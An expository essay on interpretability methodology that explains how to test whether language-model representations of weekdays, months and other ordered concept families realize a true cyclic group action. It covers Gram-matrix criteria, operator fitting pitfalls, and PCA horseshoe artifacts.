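# Testing whether a family of language-model features realizes a genuine group action

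## Groups, actions and feature families

Large language models represent the days of the week as vectors that lie close to a circle, in calendar order. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into long lists of numbers (vectors), and uses them to predict the next token. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the weekday circle in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two open models with seven and eight billion parameters. The months also lie on a circle in all three models, as do the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

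Rotating such a circle by three sevenths of a turn would move every day to the day three later, so Monday would land on Thursday and Saturday on Tuesday. If the vectors behave this way, "three days later" corresponds to one operation on vectors, the same whatever day it starts from. Following it with "two days later" gives the same result as "five days later", and seven single steps lead back to the start. Mathematicians call a system of operations like that a group action. But the vectors for things that run in order, with no way back from the last to the first, can also curve enough to look like a ring. Telling the two cases apart takes some vocabulary about what the vectors are and what a group is.

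### From a sentence to a point on a plane

All three models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At every token position, each layer adds a vector to a running sum called the residual stream. The value of this sum at one layer and position is an activation, a vector with 4,096 entries in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

A feature family is the set of vectors that a model assigns to related concepts, such as the seven weekdays. The activation for "Monday" depends on the sentence around it, so researchers average it across sentences. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) wrote 20 templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train", filled each one with all seven days, and averaged the activations for each day to get that day's centroid.

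Averaging hides much of the variation between contexts. Gupta and colleagues also collected 16-token excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. Activations for the same day varied widely across these excerpts, with a typical spread of 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. When they replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the mean of the seven variants, the spread fell to 0.23. So the preceding text mostly shifts all seven days together without changing their arrangement. An operation for "three days later" therefore has to act on a day's position relative to the centre of the family, because a rotation about the wrong centre would misplace every day.

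Seven points in 4,096 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so they are usually projected onto a plane using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and continues in this way. Projecting onto a plane keeps two of these coordinates and drops the others. In GPT-2 the circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first followed a sort of intensity that sets the radius, and Engels and colleagues compare the whole shape to a cone. They displayed the components in which the circle was clearest, which illustrates the shape fairly but is weak evidence for it. When Gupta and colleagues varied the clock time as well as the day, the first component mostly followed the hour, and the weekdays again appeared in the second and third. Neighbouring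 weekday centroids in that plane were between 44.33° and 59.81° apart, whereas perfectly even spacing would put them 360°/7, or about 51.4°, apart.

### Groups and actions

A group is a set of operations with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rule must be associative, so that (gh)k = g(hk). One operation, the identity e, must change nothing, and every operation g must have an inverse g⁻¹ that undoes it.

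The seven weekday shifts, from "zero days later" to "six days later", form a group. Two shifts combine by adding their days and dropping any full week, so "five days later" followed by "four days later" is nine days, which is the same shift as "two days later". The inverse of "three days later" is "four days later", since together they make a full week. This group is called the cyclic group of order 7, or C₇. It is cyclic because repeating one element, "one day later", generates all the others, and the order of a group is the number of elements in it.

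The days themselves do not belong to the group. "Wednesday plus Friday" has no sensible answer, whereas "Wednesday plus two" does. The days are a set on which the group acts. An action assigns to each operation g and each member x another member, g·x, under two conditions:

- e·x = x
- g·(h·x) = (gh)·x

The second condition is the more substantive one. It requires that applying two group elements in succession have the same effect as applying their product. The orbit of x is the set of elements to which the group can move x, so the orbit of Monday is all seven days of the week.

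*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) points to a stronger property of the months under the cyclic group of order 12. Exactly one shift takes any given month to any other. Choosing a base month, which is a matter of convention, therefore matches months and shifts one to one, so people can number August as 8 and then add six to it.

The order of an element is the smallest number of repetitions that gives the identity. Seven is prime, so every weekday shift except the identity has order 7. For example, repeating "three days later" from Monday goes through Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday and Friday before returning to Monday. Twelve is not prime, so month shifts have different orders: "five months later" has order 12, "three months later" has order 4 and "six months later" has order 2. These differences give a tester more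 to check. An operator for "six months later" is wrong if applying it twice does not give the identity, even if it passes other tests.

### Matrices that obey the same rules

A homomorphism is a map φ from one group to another that preserves products, so that φ(gh) = φ(g)φ(h). Counting days modulo 7 is an example: it sends "ten days later" and "three days later" to the same shift. A linear representation of a group is a homomorphism ρ into invertible matrices. For C₇ everything follows from one matrix, R, which stands for "one day later". The matrix for k days must be Rᵏ, and R⁷ must be the identity. A rotation of the plane by a seventh of a turn meets the requirement:

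```
R  =  | cos 51.4°   −sin 51.4° |   ≈   | 0.623   −0.782 |
      | sin 51.4°    cos 51.4° |       | 0.782    0.623 |
```

Other rotations also give representations, and these need not place the days in calendar order. Rotating by twice the angle, 102.9°, also returns to the start after seven steps, but the days then lie around the circle in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday.

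The vocabulary can mislead newcomers. Machine-learning papers often call an activation a "representation", a use of the word that is unrelated to ρ. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) uses group actions for a different purpose, to specify which changes of coordinates preserve a claim about activations.

Equivariance connects the calendar to the vectors. Write f(x) for the centroid of day x, measured from the centre of the family. Then f is equivariant if, for every shift g and every day x,

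f(g·x) = ρ(g)f(x).

The left side moves along the calendar and then looks up the vector, while the right side looks up the vector first and then multiplies it by a matrix. With Monday at (1, 0), the matrix for three days turns it by 154.3° to about (−0.90, 0.43), so Thursday's vector has to lie there. Real centroids only come close to this; given the gaps that Gupta and colleagues measured, a rigid turn of 51.4° misses the next day by up to about 8.4°. Whether that error is small depends on how closely the same rotation would fit seven points without cyclic structure.

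Equivariance under C₇ also implies nothing about the points between the days, since the group has no element for "half a day later". Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven discrete states than like a continuous ring. This counts against an action of all rotations of a circle but is consistent with an action of C₇.

In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) require an equivariant map f from the states of the world to a system's internal vectors. They observe that if every state has its own vector, a matching action on those vectors always exists. Any seven distinct vectors for the days of the week therefore meet the requirement. The action is g·z = f(g·f⁻¹(z)), which finds the day that z represents, shifts it, and returns the new day's vector.

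Requiring the group to act by matrices is a weak restriction in high dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, seven centred centroids will generally satisfy no linear relation except that they add up to zero. Some invertible matrix whose seventh power is the identity then carries each centroid to the next and the last to the first. Such a matrix would also exist for the days of the week in scrambled order, or for seven unrelated nouns. The existence of ρ is therefore not evidence in itself. Evidence has to come from further restrictions, such as a limit on the number of dimensions or a test on cases not used in the fit. Restricting ρ to a plane is severe, because a 2×2 matrix has four free entries and seven steps impose fourteen equations on them.

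### Four kinds of family

Weekdays and months are closed orderings, in which the step from Sunday to Monday or from December to January is like any other. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces the geometry of ordered families to how often words occur together in text. It puts calendar months and the colour wheel among the families that wrap around, and historical years and number lines among those with open ends. Wrapping around rules out one very simple operation, adding the same nonzero vector at every step. If "one day later" meant adding t, seven days later would mean adding 7t. Seven days later is the same weekday, so 7t must be zero, and therefore t must be zero.

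Years do not cycle back from 1999 to 1900, so a model could represent adding a year as a fixed step in one direction or as movement along a curved path. This makes the GPT-2 result awkward for anyone who interprets a circle as a group. Karkada and colleagues derive a curve for historical years that bends round without closing, and they find it in word embeddings (vectors learned from which words occur near each other) and in language models.

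The integers are a group under addition and act on themselves by shifts. "Add 1" has infinite order, meaning that repeating it never returns a number to its start, so a test for such a return would make no sense. No positive power of the matrix for "add 1" has to equal the identity, and any invertible matrix A gives a representation that sends n to Aⁿ. An experimenter has activations for only a finite list of integers, and no such list is closed under "add 1". If the list is 1 to 100, "add 1" takes 100 out of it. One can still test whether "add 3" followed by "add 4" agrees with "add 7" for starting numbers up to 93.

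Antonym pairs have order 2: the opposite of the opposite is the original word. Adding a fixed vector fails here as well, since t + t would have to be zero, and *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) makes this complaint about models that treat every relation as a translation. *Reflection-based Word Attribute Transfer* (2020) uses a mirror for paired words instead. The map is

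v ↦ v − 2 [(v − c)·a / (a·a)] a,

where a is perpendicular to the mirror and c is a point on it, and applying it twice gives back v. A sign flip would also do. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021) derives something close to one from word statistics: within a category of words, the antonym's vector is proportional to minus the original's. "Proportional" leaves a gap, though. If the factor were −2, two applications would give four times the original vector, and only a factor of exactly −1 has order 2.

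A single antonym pair provides almost no evidence of a group action, because any two vectors can be swapped by a reflection across the hyperplane halfway between them. The claim becomes interesting when the same reflection swaps many pairs. Fifty antonym pairs form fifty separate orbits of two words each, whereas the days of the week form one orbit of seven. "Take the opposite" is also not a well-defined operation until someone fixes the pairs, since the opposite of "old" can be "new" or "young".

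### The world, the activations and the computation

The concept "old" is untidy regardless of how any network represents it. Whether a set of concepts carries a group action depends on the concepts themselves, and this question comes before any measurement. Calendar concepts carry one by convention.

Whether the activations mirror that action is a separate question. Higgins and colleagues describe a toy world in which an object that leaves the grid at one edge returns at the opposite edge, and in which colours also run in a cycle. They trained a network on images of this world. Its internal coordinates followed the moves fairly well, and combined moves such as "right, then up" gave the correct result. But the positions lay along straight axes, so each move was a translation, and the vectors kept the order of the positions but lost the cyclic group's return to the start. The same paper also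 gives a hand-built representation in which horizontal position, vertical position and colour each have their own circle, and every move is a 2×2 rotation. GPT-2 shows the opposite mismatch, since its vectors for years form a ring although the years themselves are not cyclic.

A third question is whether the model uses the structure. Engels and colleagues tested all three models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", pairing each day of the week with every offset from one to seven days, and did the same for months.

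| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has circles for both the days of the week and the months of the year, but it does no better than blind guessing, which would get about 7 right for days and 12 for months.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues could change the answer by moving an activation around its circle. But a circle can affect the answer without being where the model does the addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B, and found the circle at the word that names the month. For "six months after August", however, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums. It converts 14 to February only in later layers. The answer agrees with the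 cyclic group of order 12, but the model does not compute it by moving around the circle of months.

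## Which conditions count as evidence of a group action

A test for a group action is informative only if passing and failing are both realistic possibilities. Looking for one vector that stands for "one day later" always fails, while looking for some matrix that maps each centroid to the next in the cycle almost always succeeds.

### Difference vectors cannot go round a cycle

Word2vec, a 2013 program that learns word vectors from text, made it common to treat a relation between words as a difference between their vectors, so that "a is to b as c is to d" becomes b − a = d − c. *Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result* (Dai, 2020) proves a theorem that implies no single difference takes each day of the week to the next.

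Suppose that a relation r has a vector t, so that b − a = t for every pair of words (a, b) that r connects. If another relation s, with vector u, connects b to c, then

c − a = (c − b) + (b − a) = u + t.

Chaining relations therefore adds their vectors. If r has finite order n greater than 1, then n repetitions of r lead back to the starting word. Those repetitions add nt, but returning to the start adds zero, so nt = 0 and hence t = 0. Every repetition of r then also has the zero vector, so "one day later" has the same vector as "three days later". The same proof applies to months, hours and antonyms.

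Dai notes that a shared direction is not enough, even though word2vec compares vectors by angle and ignores their lengths. If every step from one day to the next is a positive multiple of one direction, the seven steps add up to a positive multiple of it, which cannot be zero, so they do not return to the starting day. Allowing negative multiples puts all seven days on a single line, and then every shift lies along that line.

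Multiplication does not have this problem. Dai points out that invertible matrices can represent relations that form a group, and for a cycle of k concepts, a rotation by 1/k of a turn is enough.

The theorem limits what a vector-offset test can show. For any seven day vectors, the differences from each day to the next (including Sunday to Monday) sum to zero. If the differences are equally long, the average cosine between pairs of them is −1/6. This is true both for a perfect circle and for seven equidistant vectors with no cyclic structure, so a score for how parallel the steps are cannot distinguish the two.

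Analogy questions are more misleading. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle, a tester can try to answer "Monday is to Tuesday as Thursday is to what?" by adding Tuesday − Monday to Thursday. The result is closest to Thursday itself. If the tester excludes the words in the question, the nearest remaining day is Wednesday, which is one step backward instead of forward. Agreement among offsets is therefore evidence for an open ordering, but disagreement could come from either a cycle or a family with no geometric structure.

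Setting every difference to zero satisfies the equations, but only by giving all seven days the same vector. More generally, the operations that leave every vector unchanged form the kernel of the action, and the vectors represent only the quotient of the group by that kernel (Sun, 2026, *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*). Sun gives the example of hue vectors that go through two full periods around the colour circle, so that hues 180° apart get the same vector. Similarly, if month vectors repeated every six months, "six months later" would act as the identity, and the group acting on them would have order 6 instead of 12. A test should therefore check that different shifts have different operators.

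### Closure on the fitted points is automatic

The centroids are affinely independent in a space of thousands of dimensions, so a matrix can cycle them in any order. *Introduction to Vector Spaces, Vector Algebras, and Vector Geometries* (2011) defines a set of points as affinely independent if subtracting one of them from all the others leaves linearly independent vectors. For example, three points are affinely independent if they do not lie on one line, and four are if they do not lie in one plane.

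Seven such points v₀, …, v₆ span a flat region of six dimensions, and every point p in it has exactly one expression

p = a₀v₀ + a₁v₁ + … + a₆v₆, with a₀ + … + a₆ = 1.

Keep the coefficients and move each of them to the next day:

T(p) = a₀v₁ + a₁v₂ + … + a₆v₀.

Because the coefficients are unique, T is well defined. It sends each centroid to the next and the last to the first, so seven applications return every coefficient to its original place and T⁷ is exactly the identity. The mean of the seven points has all its coefficients equal to 1/7, so T fixes it, and with that mean as the origin, T is an ordinary matrix. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, we can extend T to an invertible matrix of order 7 on the whole space by leaving the 4,090 directions perpendicular to the flat region unchanged.

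The construction works for any cyclic order, not just the calendar's. Seven days have 6! = 720 cyclic orders, counting the two directions separately, and each has its own exact T. Twelve months have 11! = 39,916,800. An exact fit is easy because an affine map (a matrix plus a shift) on 4,096 dimensions has 16,781,312 adjustable numbers, while seven transitions impose only 28,672 equations. Measured centroids will almost always be affinely independent, since sampling noise pushes them off any plane they would otherwise share.

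If a matrix T exactly fits the seven transitions between weekday centroids, applying it seven times must return each centroid to itself, so observing that return provides no information about weekdays. Testing composition on the fitted points is equally uninformative, since T² automatically moves every day by two. Sun reaches a related conclusion by a different argument: any exact action inherits its composition law from the operations in the world, so an experiment on composition measures the error of a fitted operator and cannot falsify the group law.

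Holding out the wrap-around transition from Sunday to Monday is not a fair test if the experimenter has subtracted the mean of all seven days. The centred vectors add up to zero, so Sunday's vector is minus the sum of the other six. A matrix that maps Monday to Tuesday, and so on up to Saturday to Sunday, must then map Sunday to minus the sum of Tuesday through Sunday, which is Monday's vector. The matrix therefore predicts the held-out step correctly for every ordering of the days, including shuffled ones. A fair test needs either an operator so restricted that it could have failed to fit the first six steps, or activations from contexts not used in the fit.

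For any ordering of the seven centroids, there is also a linear map that places them in that order at the corners of a regular heptagon. A ring that appears after training a linear probe (a linear map fitted with the labels) on seven centroids is therefore not evidence of a ring in the activations. PCA does not use the labels, so a ring in its leading components is stronger evidence.

### The Gram matrix criterion

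Rotations and reflections are far more restrictive than general matrices because they preserve lengths and angles. Inner products determine both, since the inner product ⟨u, v⟩ of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The Gram matrix of a family is the table of inner products between all pairs of centroids, here computed after subtracting the centroids' mean.

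Chien and Waldron (2013), in *A characterisation of projective unitary equivalence of finite frames*, start from a standard fact. An orthogonal map, meaning a rotation, a reflection or a combination of them, carries one list of vectors to another exactly when the two lists have the same Gram matrix. Take the weekdays as one list and the weekdays shifted by a day as the other. An orthogonal matrix R with Rvⱼ = vⱼ₊₁ for every day then exists exactly when

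⟨vⱼ₊₁, vₖ₊₁⟩ = ⟨vⱼ, vₖ⟩ for all j and k, counted modulo 7.

One direction holds because an orthogonal map preserves inner products. For the other, let R send Σcⱼvⱼ to Σcⱼvⱼ₊₁. The squared length of the result is Σcⱼcₖ⟨vⱼ₊₁, vₖ₊₁⟩, which by the condition equals Σcⱼcₖ⟨vⱼ, vₖ⟩, the squared length of the original. So R preserves lengths. It is also well defined, because two ways of writing the same vector differ by a combination of length zero, which R sends to another combination of length zero.

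The inner product of two days' vectors must depend only on how many steps separate the days. A matrix with this pattern is circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted one place. *The number of harmonic frames of prime order* (2012) uses the fact that the first column of such a matrix determines the rest. This is a strong condition for weekdays. A centred Gram matrix of seven vectors has 21 free entries, but a circulant one has only 3, for days one, two and three steps apart. That leaves 18 equations that the data could violate for weekdays, and the same count for months gives 60.

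Real centroids will violate all of these equations slightly, so it is useful to measure by how much. One can replace every entry of the Gram matrix with the average over all pairs the same number of steps apart, then measure how much of the original matrix the averages reproduce. Storan and colleagues apply this kind of averaging to tables of how often month names occur together in text, where it explains 87 per cent of the variation.

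Such a figure means little without a baseline. Seven points evenly spaced along a straight line have no cyclic symmetry, yet averaging reproduces 25 per cent of the squared size of their Gram matrix. Seven points that are all equally far from one another score 100 per cent, whether they are in calendar order or any other. They form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional relative of the tetrahedron, and *Numerically erasure-robust frames* (2012) proves that every permutation of its corners is a symmetry. For word vectors of unit length at right angles to each other, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives the matrix that carries out a permutation as U = EPEᵀ, where the columns of E are the vectors and P is the permutation. U acts as a lookup table, in which Eᵀ identifies the word, P replaces it with another, and E supplies the new word's vector.

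Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly perpendicular, so the vectors for seven unrelated nouns could come close to passing the Gram test if they have similar lengths. The relevant comparison is between the calendar order and shuffled orders of the same seven vectors.

### Linear actions and ellipses

The condition is weaker if the matrix may change lengths. An invertible matrix that sends each vⱼ to vⱼ₊₁ exists exactly when the shift preserves every linear relation among the vectors, meaning that Σcⱼvⱼ₊₁ = 0 whenever Σcⱼvⱼ = 0. Seven centred points in general position satisfy only one independent relation, that they sum to zero, and every permutation preserves it. Seven vectors that span a plane satisfy five independent relations, and few permutations preserve them all.

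An ellipse separates the two conditions. Take seven evenly spaced points on a circle and double their first coordinate, so that Monday lies at (2, 0) and Tuesday at about (1.25, 0.78). The matrix

```
T  =  | 0.623   −1.564 |
      | 0.391    0.623 |
```

carries each day to the next, and T⁷ is the identity. But the squared lengths of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday are 4, 2.17 and 1.15, whereas a rotation would need them to be equal. The ellipse has a linear action of C₇ and no orthogonal one.

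*Designing tight frames for quantum computing* (2026) gives a computable form of the linear condition. Whitening the vectors rescales the space so that they spread equally in all the directions they span. A permutation of the vectors comes from a linear symmetry exactly when it leaves the Gram matrix of the whitened vectors unchanged. Whitening turns the ellipse back into the circle. For seven centred points in general position, it always produces the Gram matrix of a simplex, with 6/7 on the diagonal and −1/7 everywhere else. Whitening seven centroids by their own spread in 4,096 dimensions therefore erases their original geometry.

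The table counts how many of the 720 cyclic orders of seven points have an exact action of each kind.

| Arrangement of seven points | Orders with a linear action | Orders with an orthogonal action |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced on a circle | 6 | 6 |
| The same circle stretched into an ellipse | 6 | 0 |
| Evenly spaced on a straight line | 0 | 0 |
| General position in 4,096 dimensions | 720 | 0 |
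| All equally far apart | 720 | 720 |

The informative outcome is a small nonzero number. The six orders on the circle each step through the week by a fixed number of days, from one to six.

### Which inner product?

Whether the ellipse should count as a failure depends on whether the ordinary inner product between activations plays a role in the model's computation. *Highly symmetric lines* (2022) shows that a change of basis can always turn a family generated by a finite group of invertible matrices into one whose vectors have equal length. So a family that passes the linear test but fails the Gram test still has a rotation under some other inner product.

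*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, by Yao, Li and Liu (September 2026), argues that a claim about activations is incomplete until it specifies which changes of coordinates merely redescribe the activations, what kind of mathematical object the claim concerns, what procedure extracts that object, and what property the object is claimed to have. Changing coordinates and then extracting the object must give the same result as extracting it and then changing coordinates, and the property must hold in both descriptions.

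Yao and colleagues compare three groups of coordinate changes. Affine maps preserve dimensions and linear dependence but not angles. Similarities, which combine rotations, reflections and shifts with a uniform change of scale, also preserve angles. Isometries leave out the change of scale, so they preserve lengths as well.

Claims about the weekdays differ in which coordinate changes preserve them. Suppose an operator T of order 7 moves the days within a plane. A change of coordinates A turns T into ATA⁻¹, which also has order 7, so this claim holds in every affine description. The claim that the operator is a rotation may not hold after the change, because ATA⁻¹ can stretch some directions and shrink others. That claim requires a stated inner product, and in general only similarities preserve it. Preserving a claim about the circle's radius requires isometries.

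The evidence can also depend on an inner product that is not part of the claim. PCA uses the ordinary inner product, so an affine change of coordinates can alter the directions it finds. If the plane was found with PCA, even the claim about an operator of order 7 in that plane depends on the ordinary inner product.

A model's architecture sometimes determines which inner products are available. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions, scores a pair of positions by the inner product of a query vector and a key vector. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix, and all keys by the inverse of its transpose, leaves every score the same. Two models could therefore compute the same function while the weekday keys form a circle in one and an ellipse in the other. Many transformers also rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position. Fewer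 transformations then preserve the scores, but Yao and colleagues show that separate planes can still be rescaled independently, which changes lengths and angles. These transformations don't affect the residual stream, where Engels and colleagues found their circles, so they don't rule out claims about angles there.

Yao and colleagues accept the objection that the geometry of a model's trained weights is a fact even if other weights would do the same job. But they reply that this fact describes only that model, and that any broader claim requires showing that the geometry recurs across training runs.

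They also hold that a claim is stronger when it stays true under a larger group of redescriptions. This principle has a limit for seven centroids in 4,096 dimensions, because some invertible map takes any seven points in general position to any other seven such points. Yao and colleagues describe the same degeneracy in comparisons between models. When the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a similarity measure that is unchanged by all invertible linear maps generally cannot distinguish two models. A claim about a weekday action in the full space therefore has to use an inner product or data beyond the seven centroids.

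### Next and previous look the same

Even a perfect Gram matrix does not determine the direction of time. Write C(d) for the inner product of two days d steps apart. Inner products are symmetric, so C(d) = C(−d), and Storan and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for all finite groups. For example, if the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday has an inner product of 0.623 with both Tuesday and Sunday.

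Reversing the week therefore leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. By the Gram criterion, some orthogonal map must then fix Monday and swap Tuesday with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. Reversals of this kind and the seven rotations together form the dihedral group of the regular heptagon, which contains its 14 symmetries. *An Optimal Algorithm for Strict Circular Seriation* (2021) studies how to recover a circular order from the dissimilarities between objects. Dissimilarities are also symmetric, so if an order fits them, its reverse does too.

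An experimenter who knows the labels can still compute the matrix R that maps Monday's centroid to Tuesday's. But R⁻¹ is an equally good symmetry of the centroids, and their arrangement doesn't determine which of the two matrices corresponds to "after". Identifying it requires evidence that distinguishes the two directions, such as the difference between a model's answers to "two days after Monday" and "two days before Monday".

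Averaging over shifts gives the same score to all six orders that step through the week by a fixed number of days, not only to the calendar order and its reverse. This is because a Gram matrix that is unchanged by a one-day shift is also unchanged by a two-day shift, and the converse holds because four two-day shifts make a one-day shift. A shuffle test based on this score therefore cannot produce a p-value below 6/720, or 1 in 120, for weekdays, however perfect the circle. To pick out the calendar order, the test must also use the fact that neighbouring days lie close together, but a smooth ordering can have that property without any group action.

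### Four levels of claim

Statements that a model "represents weekdays as a cyclic group" can mean at least four things.

The weakest condition is **symmetric geometry**, in which shifting the calendar leaves the centroids' Gram matrix nearly the same. For weekdays, this requires 18 equations that the centroids could fail to satisfy, rather than only requiring that a matrix exist. Symmetric geometry would be refuted if shuffled orders scored as well as the calendar order. A Sunday–Monday inner product well below those of the other neighbouring pairs would also count against it, because an open ordering that bends round without closing produces that pattern.

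**An operator that transfers** must work on cases that were not used to fit it. This is an additional prediction because the seven centroids don't determine how an operator should act on the other 4,090 directions, and activations from new sentences vary in those directions. Failure on unseen cases would refute the claim, as would equal success after scrambling the labels.

Being able to read the day off an activation does not establish a group action. Sun gives an example in which the world has two coordinates (u, v), a network keeps only u, and the task is to report u. The network can do the task perfectly, but if the operation in the world swaps u and v, no operator on the network's vectors can reproduce it, because the new value of u was in the discarded coordinate. Sun also distinguishes an exact action from a fitted operator. A bad fit can mean that the activations lack the information,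 or only that the chosen class of operators was too narrow, so a nonlinear operator might still work when a linear one fails.

To test for **a causal effect**, researchers apply the operator to an activation while the model is running and check whether the answer changes as the shift would change it. With a three-day shift, for example, a prompt about Monday should get the answer for Thursday. This ties the geometry to the model's behaviour. The claim fails if the answers stay the same, or if random operators of similar size move them to the right day just as often. Good geometric scores do not guarantee the effect. In Sun's work on hue in image models, a random orthogonal operator could score higher than a correctly fitted one on a geometric measure while completely destroying the downstream behaviour.

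The most demanding claim is that the model performs **a computation that obeys the group law**, meaning that it reaches its own answers by composing shifts. Correct answers do not establish this, since a table of all 49 weekday sums would produce them too. Tracing the computation and finding a different method would refute the claim. Feucht and colleagues found such a method, ordinary addition, in Llama-3.1-8B. But ordinary addition also obeys a group law, that of the integers, so a claim at this level has to specify which group acts on which vectors, and at which layers.

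## How a smooth ordering can look like a cycle

If four concepts A, B, C and D lie in a row and similarity halves with each step, neighbours have an inner product of 0.5, concepts two steps apart 0.25, and the two ends 0.125. Each concept's inner product with itself is 1. The row doesn't close into a cycle, since D is less similar to A than to any other concept. A PCA plot of the four vectors still places them around the centre in the order A, B, C, D.

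The row has to bend because the distances grow too slowly for a straight line. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the inner product, which gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75 for one, two and three steps, so D is hardly farther from A than C is. On a straight line, the squared distances would be 1, 4 and 9.

In PCA, the bend comes from the eigenvectors of the centred Gram matrix. Each eigenvector gives the concepts' positions along one component, up to scale, and its eigenvalue measures how far the concepts spread along that component.

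| Component | A | B | C | D | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.63 | 0.32 | −0.32 | −0.63 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0.5625 |
| Third | 0.19 | −0.39 | 0.39 | −0.19 | 0.375 |

The first component changes steadily from one end of the ordering to the other. The second is high at both ends and low in the middle, so plotting one against the other gives a U. Measured from the centre, neighbours are about 80° apart and the two ends are 119° apart, so the U is easy to mistake for a slightly stretched square.

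If the row is closed into a ring, so that D is one step from A, the similarities from A become 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, and the centred eigenvalues become 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. The first two components now have equal spread, which they did not in the open row, and the four points form an exact square in the plane of those components.

### Horseshoes

Statisticians call the bent row a horseshoe. David Kendall came across it around 1970 while working on how to order archaeological finds, and ecologists see it when the mix of species changes gradually along a slope or shoreline. In *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods* (2008), Diaconis, Goel and Holmes worked out the mathematics for votes in the United States House of Representatives.

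They took the 401 members who had voted on at least 90 per cent of 669 roll calls in 2005 and defined the distance between two members as roughly the share of votes on which they disagreed. Such distances are most meaningful when they are small, so they replaced each distance d with 1 − e⁻ᵈ, which hardly changes short distances and compresses long ones. They then used multidimensional scaling, a method closely related to PCA that turns a table of dissimilarities into a map. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

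Their model has no cycle anywhere in it. Each member sits at a point between 0 and 1 on a left–right scale, and each bill has a random cut-point that separates the yes votes from the no votes. Two members disagree when the cut-point falls between them, so their probability of disagreeing equals the distance between them. For members evenly spaced along the scale, the first two components after the compression are approximately

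- sin(3.67(x − ½)), with eigenvalue 0.07
- cos(6.39(x − ½)), up to a constant, with eigenvalue 0.02.

If all the distances were known exactly, classical scaling would put the members back on a straight line. The waves appear because the compressed table contains similar values for large and very large distances.

The horseshoe depends little on the exact form of the decay. Diaconis and colleagues point out that their matrix is totally positive, a condition on the determinants of its square sub-blocks. The first eigenvector of such a matrix can be taken to rise steadily and the second to have a single peak, so plotting one against the other always gives a horseshoe.

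### Sine waves from a random walk

Even a family ordered only by random drift produces the pattern. In a random walk, each position is the previous position plus an independent random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove that for a long walk in many dimensions, the projection onto principal component k follows cos(πkt/n), where t is the step number and n is the total number of steps. Component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first has about 61 per cent and the second 15 per cent, a ratio of 4 to 1. They simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and its projections closely matched the formula.

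Plotting two such components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure a point traces when its horizontal and vertical positions oscillate at different frequencies. For the first two components the curve is part of a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The result holds for any steps with zero mean and finite covariance, provided they vary in many more directions than there are steps. With seven or twelve concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the steps can easily meet that last condition.

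Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. PCA can produce "phantom oscillations", wave-like components that appear even when the data contain no oscillation. Commenting on a paper by Shinn about this effect, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* that a method like PCA optimizes for particular statistical features of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

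In the proof for random walks, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein replace the matrix of steps with one that differs only in a single corner entry, which links the last position to the first. They note that the altered matrix describes a closed walk exactly. The replacement makes no difference in the limit of a very long walk, but with only seven calendar concepts it changes the eigenvalues considerably. The table gives the eigenvalues for seven positions in the limit of many dimensions, first for independent steps of average squared length 1, then for the same walk conditioned to return to its start.

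| Walk | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 5.05 | 1.33 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Closed | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

### Where the similarities come from

In language models, a likely source of such similarities is the text itself. Karkada and colleagues start from the probability Pᵢⱼ that words i and j occur near each other and compare it with PᵢPⱼ, the probability expected by chance. Their measure is

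Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is positive for pairs that occur together more often than chance and is close to log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ). Programs like word2vec approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of this table. If the vectors have enough dimensions and the table has no negative eigenvalues, the inner product of two word vectors equals the table's entry for the two words.

The theory then assumes that Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between concepts i and j, so January and March should have the same value as June and August. This assumption covers both cyclic and linear orderings, which differ in how distance is measured. The distance between two months is counted the shorter way around the year, while the distance between two years is the difference between them.

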